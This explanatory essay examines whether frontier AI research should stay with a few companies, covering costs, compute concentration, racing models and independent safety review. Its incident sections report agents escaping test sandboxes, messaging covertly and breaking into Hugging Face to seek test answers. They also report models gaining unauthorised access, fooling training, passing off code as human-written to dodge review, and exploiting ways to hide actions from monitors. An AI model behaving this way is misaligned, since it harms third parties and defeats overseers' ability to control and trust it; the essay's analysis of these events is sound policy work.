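# Should frontier AI research be left to a few private companies? Concentration, the comparison with drug regulation, and independent safety review

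## What is frontier AI research, and why do so few companies do it?

Frontier AI research is designing, training and testing the most capable general-purpose AI models. A handful of companies do almost all of it, and they largely decide for themselves whether a new model is safe to use and sell. People disagree about whether this arrangement is sensible, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing who the companies are, what they spend and why hardly anyone else joins them.

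A *frontier AI model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023, but newer models surpassed it long ago. A *frontier developer* is any organization that trains frontier AI models, whether a company, a university or a ministry.

*Compute* is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, by running huge quantities of text and other data through it. Inference is the running of the finished model. Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, and one unit is the capacity of a single H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an *open-weight model*. With a closed model, customers send requests to the developer's servers and never hold the parameters.

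*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. It is large but easy to overlook, since customers don't see it. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. That figure does not separate released versions of Claude from unreleased ones.

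### The companies at the frontier

No official register of frontier developers exists. The most useful list is in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. The list names five top developers and estimates how much compute each had in use in December 2025. The table shows those estimates alongside the number of "notable" models each company released in 2025, as counted in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

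| Developer | Kind of body, late 2026 | Compute in use, December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company under a nonprofit foundation; not listed | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 19 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, whose parent Alphabet is a listed company | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 12 (all of Google) |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation; listed in November 2026 | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 7 |
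| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Part of Meta, a listed company | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 3 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 5 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that the order of the top two is close to a guess. All five belong to American groups. A longer list would include Chinese companies such as Alibaba, which released 11 notable models in 2025, and DeepSeek, which released four. Stanford HAI finds that American models still take more compute to train than Chinese ones, but it cannot fully substantiate this for recent years because the American companies have stopped reporting how much they use.

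SpaceX, which owns xAI according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it did so in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027. Four of the five are now publicly traded or owned by a company that is, so "private" in this debate has to mean "not run by a state".

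Anthropic has an unusual legal form. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and adds a duty to consider the people whom its conduct materially affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) calls the public benefit status "a bigger deal" than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and warns that some investors might value the shares lower because of it.

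### Why the number is so small

Stanford HAI reports that developers train leading models on tens of trillions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), in runs that can last more than 100 days. Outsiders cannot easily estimate what such a run costs today, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models.

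But entering the field costs far more than a single training run. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and it saw the same pattern at other developers. A newcomer would have to pay for failed experiments as well as the successful run. Epoch AI also estimated that a company with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once, so a run that was once at the frontier would take up only a few per cent of that company's chips.

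Anthropic's stock-market filings provide rare data on the cost of frontier AI research. Using them, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If it still splits its compute about evenly between research and serving customers, as it did in 2025, about $25 billion of that will go to research. Public funding has never matched this scale. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* reports that US federal agencies spent or planned to spend $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, about what Google had spent on DeepMind alone two years earlier.

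Frontier developers also need chips and buildings to house them. OpenAI's fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Developers have to order this capacity long before they can use it, and Anthropic says it buys 12 to 18 months ahead. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has now signed purchase and lease contracts worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute, of which $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months. Its contracts with Google and Amazon set minimum payments whether or not it uses the machines. A developer that misjudges demand two years ahead could be ruined, and few organisations are able to take that risk.

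Companies with enough money can't always get chips immediately, either. Nvidia's products make up over 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Anthropic had spare cash but still had to buy capacity at short notice in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $5 billion, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

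Researchers are scarce in a different way. Much of the craft of training large models is not written down, as Brookings points out, so it spreads only when the people who know it move. Companies have therefore recruited those people, and their hiring of AI faculty away from American computer science departments has risen eightfold since 2006. Anthropic, with about 5,300 staff, took in more than $6.6 million of revenue per employee in the year to September 2026, and it pays partly in shares that staff can now begin to sell. Universities can offer nothing comparable. Meanwhile, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI.

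Revenue sustains frontier AI research. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that it kept 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year before. After partners' fees and marketing, the figure is 66 cents. Most of what remains goes back into research. A better model brings in more customers, whose payments buy the compute for the next model, and a laboratory with nothing to sell cannot fund its research this way.

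The circle does not fully pay for itself. Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had operating costs of $34.5 billion, including $18.8 billion for compute, against revenue of $33.2 billion. It had also raised $141.1 billion from investors by the end of September, and most of that was still in the bank. But the five largest contracts it has signed would cost about $103 billion a year on average, more than twice its annual revenue at the second-quarter pace. Investors are paying for growth they expect. Google and Meta can draw on older businesses instead, which is one reason they can keep competing without Anthropic's growth.

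Even fewer companies may be able to do frontier research if AI models can help build better ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to use Claude to build its own successors, with a warning to investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If it works, the best model becomes an input to research, and using it internally gives its owner a lead that outsiders cannot get by paying for access.

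### How concentrated is it?

Several figures circulate in the press, and they differ a good deal in age and quality.

The claim that industry makes over 90% of important AI models comes from Stanford HAI, which took it from a database kept by Epoch AI. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models in the database for 2025. Academia produced one on its own and five together with companies. Epoch AI chooses the entries by hand, for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for being widely cited, so the figure is a share of a selected list, not of all AI models. Older measures show a similar pattern. By Brookings' count, industry made 96% of the largest models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. The five developers in the table account for just under half of the notable models (46 of 95), so "industry" is a broader group than "the frontier".

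Emma Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) states that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, but gives no source. The closest well-documented figure is Epoch AI's estimate that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Other companies presumably own much of the remaining 29%, so companies' total share may well be above 80%. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

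OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, which gives the owners of the chips a say in who can be a frontier developer. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that the five frontier developers together use about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a little over a third of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI reports worldwide. Epoch AI likewise concludes that most AI compute probably goes elsewhere, which suggests that the frontier developers have not already bought up all of it.

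Hatheway also writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhD graduates "today" take jobs in the private sector. Brookings gives the same figure for 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and the share may have changed since. The 2020 share was high compared with the life sciences, the field that supplies the drug industry, where companies hired between 30% and 40% of new PhD graduates over the same years.

It is harder to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Brookings, writing in the early years of ChatGPT, judged most open models to be far behind. By 2025 the gap was less clear. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, achieved results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data. This is evidence that a small laboratory's model can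 perform comparably to a frontier developer's far larger one on some tests, but it is weak evidence about the gap in late 2026, because Grok 4 dates from 2025 and several benchmarks cannot cover everything a model does. Developers also differ in how much of a model they release. Unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release in 2025, after access through the developer's servers, yet 80 of the 95 notable models came out without their training code. When a model has open weights without training code, outsiders can run it but cannot retrace how the developer made it.

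### Who does the research, who owns it and who judges it

Complaints about concentration often conflate three questions: who does the research, who owns the results, and who judges whether they are safe. At Anthropic, the answers partly differ. Its employees do the research, but ownership is much wider. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and both also sell Anthropic compute, resell Claude and compete with it. The company still judges safety itself. Hatheway's example is Anthropic's decision in 2026 to withhold a model, Mythos, because of its cybersecurity risks. She grants that many see the decision as an attempt to be responsible, but objects that the public had to rely on the discretion of a few executives. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,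 does test models from the main developers, but under voluntary agreements.

An unusual ownership structure also does not guarantee independent safety review. Mowshowitz doubts that the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a safety body. He thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance, one that the founders and employees can overrule if they act together. Public ownership would not guarantee independent review either, because a government laboratory could train and own a frontier model and still be the only judge of its safety.

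People compare AI with medicines because of how drug safety is judged. A pharmaceutical company does its own research, owns the resulting drug and runs the clinical trials, but in the United States the Food and Drug Administration sets the terms of those trials and can refuse to let the drug be sold. Hatheway points to this system and finds no equivalent for AI. She slightly overstates the contrast when she writes that other high-stakes industries do not leave companies to evaluate their own risks. Drug companies produce much of the evidence on their own products, although the regulator makes the final decision. The drug model appeals to people who think only large companies can afford frontier research, because those companies could keep the research and the profits, and only the power to delay a release would move to a regulator.

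## Is frontier research safer in the hands of a few companies?

The main safety argument for concentrating frontier research in a few companies is that a developer that fears losing to a rival has a reason to test less and release sooner, and each additional rival may strengthen that reason. The main argument against it is that companies that profit from a model may be poor judges of the danger it poses to other people. Both arguments predate 2026, but the best evidence for either now comes from events that year, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) broke into other organisations' computers during safety tests.

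### Why fewer rivals might race less

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of competition in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and only the first to finish counts. Chance sets each team's capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

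Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, even a weak team can win by dropping its precautions.

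In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose there are n teams, all equally careful, and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. The cut also has a cost. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, and this gives the formula:

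s = µ / (e × n)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(e × n). If µ is at least e × n, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

When µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. If every team starts at 0.5 and one cuts its level by 0.01, that team gains 0.005 however many teams there are. With two teams, its expected loss is also 0.005, so the cut is pointless. With five, the expected loss is only 0.002, because a team with four rivals would win one time in five and the extra danger counts against it only when it wins. So it makes the cut, and the others do the same until all of them reach 0.2.

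Enmity also matters, since halving it to 0.5 removes the risk with two teams and lowers it to 60% with five. If teams know their own capability, or everyone's, the risk at the original settings rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception to the rule that fewer teams are safer. When each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters far more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. With µ at 10 and enmity at 1, for example, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, so the race is nearly safe either way.

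The formula supports today's arrangement less than it first seems to. At the original settings, going from twenty teams to five lowers the risk only from 95% to 80%, and most of the benefit comes from the last few reductions in the number of teams. With five American frontier developers and Chinese companies competing with them, the world has gained little of that benefit. Someone who takes the model seriously should probably want a single merged project rather than a handful of competing companies.

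The model also leaves a lot out. Nobody has measured µ or e for the real industry, so the percentages show the direction of an effect and are not forecasts. The race happens once and has one winner, whereas real developers release several AI systems a year and can learn from accidents. The model has no customers, who will pay more for a reliable product, and no governments or courts. Armstrong and colleagues note that a fuller version could let enmity vary between teams and make knowledge of capabilities uncertain. Perhaps the most important omission is the harm to people outside the race. The teams in the model suffer from a disaster as much as anyone can, and they still accept a 50% chance of one, but real companies might bear only a small part of the damage.

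### Pauses, weights and oversight

A small group of companies can also negotiate, probably faster than a large one could. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" to slow the growth of capabilities until safety research catches up. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Four people could therefore speak for four of the five largest frontier developers.

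An endorsement is still far from a joint pause, partly because American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* points out that a pact to slow down could look like such an agreement. Existing legal protection for joint research covers only part of the problem. Amodei asked for a waiver, which *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls "a ruse". *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, complains that only rich, established companies could afford to follow rules of this kind. Whatever Amodei's motives, companies that can easily agree to slow down can just as easily agree to keep a competitor out.

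Amodei himself thinks regulation would work better than a voluntary deal, because it would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate. But even American regulation would not bind Chinese developers, and Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, expects their cooperation to be hard to get.

The argument about weights (a model's trained parameters) is stronger. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how people use the model, block some requests and withdraw it. Asawa and Gonzalez argue for far more open science in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, but they concede that nobody can yet enforce safeguards on an open-weight model after its release. Guarding weights also takes money and people. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began a security drive in April, reduced the number of accounts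 with standing access to weights and customer data, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which is more engineers than a small laboratory has.

On the other hand, keeping very valuable weights in a few places attracts more capable thieves. Anthropic started its security drive partly because it thought its Mythos model was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers. It also worries about its own models breaking out, a danger that grows with capability wherever the weights are. Secrecy may also only delay the spread of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities that caused the company's own incident in July.

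A regulator can follow five companies more easily than five hundred, but it also has to understand their work. Asawa and Gonzalez argue that nearly everyone with close knowledge of frontier models works for a frontier developer, so policymakers end up taking advice from the companies they are supposed to regulate. Governments can also come to depend on these companies for money. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI despite this dependence.

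### Why the companies may be poor judges

Economists distinguish the private cost of an action, which falls on whoever takes it, from the social cost, which falls on everyone. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company can earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model a month early, and that the haste adds a 1% chance of an accident causing $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, twice the gain. But if the company itself would lose only $20 billion, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected loss is $200 million, so it can still expect to profit from releasing early. Nobody at the company has to be malicious or stupid for it to make this choice.

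This problem remains when there are fewer rivals. A monopolist with no race to win would still make the $1 billion and leave most of the damage to others. Size helps in one way, since a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can compensate victims for damage that would bankrupt a start-up. Whether it does depends on the law and on whether anyone finds out what happened.

Asawa and Gonzalez note that even when developers invite outsiders to evaluate their models, the developers decide who gets access, what the evaluators may examine and how much of the result becomes public. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers investigating the July break-in to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's own timeline of the trouble, however, starts in May.

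Competition can also weaken safety promises. A company can easily promise to stop if its models become too dangerous, as long as that seems far off. When it gets closer, stopping means losing customers and investors to a rival. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it was without adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

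This is very close to the result Armstrong and colleagues derived for a race in which every team knows how far along the others are. The leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so a team with a narrow lead takes few precautions. The change can still be defended on the grounds that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead, which would make nobody safer. But if that defence is correct, the public can't rely on any single company's promise to pause, even if the promise was sincere when made. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and adds that Amodei's own company is winning the race.

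Finally, a few similar systems can fail together. If thousands of businesses build on the same three or four models, a fault in one model reaches a large part of the economy at once, which is why Asawa and Gonzalez call the developers potential single points of failure. The developers also share suppliers. A headline listed alongside ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* traces "misconfigurations" behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to one testing company, Irregular. Adding more developers would reduce this danger only if they worked differently from one another, for example by using different contractors.

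### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its agents could attack software when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never meant to release. According to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped their test environment, and roughly 95% of them were running that model. They were supposed to work separately, without internet access, but they found ways to get online and leave each other messages, and hundreds of them joined the attack.

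The agents were looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 dominated the agents' messages. Most agents already had the answer the test required but had wrongly concluded that the scoring demanded more, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their results. Some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop others from moving private data. The rest gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data.

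OpenAI had several chances to prevent this but "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and others getting forbidden internet access. By 4 July the agents' activity had crashed an internal service. The security team repaired it, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. The people leading the repair didn't know what the first team had seen. The agents were back online by 8 July and attacked Hugging Face over the following days. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, made the connection the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

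The most damaging detail is that OpenAI did not use its existing monitoring system on these tests. The system reads a model's written reasoning and looks for misbehaviour, and OpenAI already used it on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI later estimated that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that come with ChatGPT. OpenAI had left such protections off to measure what the models could do, which is a legitimate reason. Still, it had protected its customers better than it protected strangers whose computers its tests might reach, roughly as one would expect from the argument about private and social cost.

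### Breaches at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside testing environment had an internet connection that should have been closed, and the models had been told in the test instructions that there was no connection. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

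Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected by the July incidents, and neither knew of the intrusions until the company investigated and told them. This is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to report its own failures, but a less willing company could easily have kept quiet. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, so even an honest developer may not know what its models will do.

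KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also found its AI systems hacking into places where they should not have been. The problem extends beyond American companies. The Canadian developer Cohere said in October that a model from Alibaba had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a closed test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

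These incidents can support either side. If careful, well-funded companies lose control of their agents, giving the same abilities to hundreds of less careful developers looks like a bad idea. But the incidents also make it harder to argue that those few companies need no outside check. They are better evidence against self-supervision than against concentration, because nobody has tested what happens when a hundred laboratories have a model this capable.

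### How far the companies restrained themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for successful attempts) on its latest models intended for deployment. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring to all tool-using reinforcement learning and tests of its stronger models, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. Nolan (2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a training pause over the attacks.

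In September, another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. ITPro reports that OpenAI did so because the agent failed to stay within the scope of its tasks.

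OpenAI's decision to shelve a product it could have sold is some of the best evidence for self-restraint, along with Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. Anthropic had also acted before the summer's scandals. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model had learned to fool its training process. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. These delays are hard to explain if the companies care only about winning the race.

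Yet according to the same account, speed had caused the problem. By spring Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and its human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings that turned out to be correct. The company suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to the July incidents.

The timing of the pauses also weakens the case. OpenAI's two pauses came after its agents had reached the internet, and Anthropic's summer pause came after its models had entered other people's systems. None of these pauses stopped all research. OpenAI promises to slow down or stop when continuing would pose an unacceptable risk, but it decides for itself what is unacceptable and when the risk has passed. When it resumed training on 1 October, it said it had fixed the weaknesses it had found. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit safety groups, had separately found several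 vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

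The companies also did not pause together. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped different work for different lengths of time. Anthropic distinguishes a company's own decision to pause from pacing the whole field, which it says needs government and industry to cooperate. Having few developers made a joint pause easier to discuss, but none had happened by November.

### California's lawsuit

State governments were less patient. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened a formal investigation in September, and on 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

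California makes two claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other people's systems. The second is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs any benefit to society.

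The complaint says that OpenAI admitted to state investigators that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests. KPBS reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The figure is OpenAI's own count of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. If the count is accurate, the public record was badly incomplete until a government with legal powers asked. Even then, the state says, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. The complaint also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

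In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The first point may be a fair objection to suing only OpenAI, but it is a poor defence of leaving safety to the companies, because it implies that none of them has solved the problem.

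California is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company that has committed to about $50 billion of compute this year. But the court might count violations quite differently, and the surrender of profits could cost far more. The court has not yet ruled on any of the claims.

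## What does concentration do to science, competition and political power?

Even if the frontier developers solved every safety problem, they would still hold much of the money, chips and expertise that AI research needs. This concentration affects universities, start-ups and governments, though the evidence is much better for universities than for governments.

### How research moved into companies

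In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published the best-known study of industry's influence on AI research, in the journal *Science*. According to MIT Sloan, they found that companies were taking the lead from universities in basic research and influencing its direction. They measured research inputs (data, people and compute) and outputs (papers, large models and top scores on benchmarks, the field's standard tests).

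The main figures come from Brookings. In 2020, 38% of papers at ten leading AI conferences had an industry co-author, up from 22% in 2000. Across 20 benchmarks, companies working alone or with a university had the best model 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% of the time in 2022. By 2021, industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. In Canada, academics' demand for AI chips on the national research platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the platform could meet only a fifth of it.

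In many fields this would matter less, because universities do the basic science and companies turn it into products. Ahmed and his co-authors argue that the two are harder to separate in AI. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT. It was basic research, and companies built it into their models almost immediately. If the same work advances both the science and the products, the companies that dominate the products also strongly influence the science.

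The worry is that companies will neglect unprofitable research. Brookings cites a 2020 study which found that company researchers focused on methods that need a lot of data and compute, and did less work on ethics or health care. This is fairly weak evidence of harm because, even if the companies were biased, the methods they favored went on to produce today's frontier models.

Newer studies give a more mixed picture. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) checked the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences for company funding. The share of papers with such funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are far lower than the 38% above because they count grants, not co-authors. About 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or nonprofit funding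 and 2% of those with none. Company-funded papers also cited each other slightly more than expected. The study leaves out NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, because the database did not cover it. It also cannot separate the effect of the money from the companies' skill at picking good researchers.

Academics still seem to write most of the papers on foundation models (the large general-purpose models that include those at the frontier), but companies seem to make most of the models these papers are about. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,517 papers on foundation models from 2022 to 2024. The senior author worked at a university in 4,851 cases and at a company in 1,425. The typical paper used only four chips, though this figure is rough because about five papers in six did not state how many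 they used. Only 13% of the papers dealt with pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Most of the others studied how to adapt or run an existing model, very often Meta's open-weight Llama.

### What outsiders cannot study

Outsiders can learn a lot about a model just by using it. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial face-recognition systems had racial and gender biases. Anyone who can send a system enough test cases can do this kind of work.

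Other questions need more access. Without the training data, a researcher often can't tell whether a model solved a problem or was trained on the answer. Examining what happens inside the model while it works requires the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity and found signs that it recognises such actions as transgressions even while carrying them out. An outsider who saw only the model's answers could not have checked this.

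Anthropic also removed the safeguards against harmful answers from a version of the model and tested whether it could help with biological weapons. Researchers who have only the public version can't measure how much dangerous knowledge those safeguards hold back. And only frontier developers can run the most informative experiment, which is to train a frontier model in two different ways and compare the results.

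Researchers can use open-weight models as substitutes, but a finding about a smaller model may not hold for a frontier one. Companies could also disclose more. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 kinds of information they could publish. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from tougher criteria and from newly added companies, two of which, xAI and Midjourney, scored only 14 each. But seven of the nine companies that appeared in both years scored lower, and OpenAI fell 14 points and Meta 29. Google, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose far more than most do, although IBM is not one of the five frontier developers.

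### Can company laboratories do the science instead?

One reply is that companies do good science themselves. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites a finding that papers by industry teams are more likely to be disruptive and highly cited. Companies also publish safety research, including some that is unflattering to them. Anthropic's 319-page system card includes a case in which Claude tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. A university would have had little chance of discovering this, because it happened during work inside the company.

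Defenders also point to Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, where physicists invented the transistor. Distressed Scientists' *The Next Bell Labs*, a personal blog post, credits the lab with about 503 patents a year at its peak and argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the companies most likely to host a successor. AT&T's telephone monopoly paid for the lab, which lost funding and saw its priorities shift after the government broke up the company.

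The comparison with Bell Labs offers limited reassurance, because AT&T could be patient as a monopoly with regulated returns, whereas frontier developers have to outdo their rivals and please investors. Bell Labs is therefore an argument for a single, regulated company, which hardly anyone in this debate wants. The blog proposes that companies publish their fundamental research but keep the training of giant models to themselves. Outsiders would then have more to read, but they still couldn't check the claims that depend on having the model.

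### Why size protects the leaders

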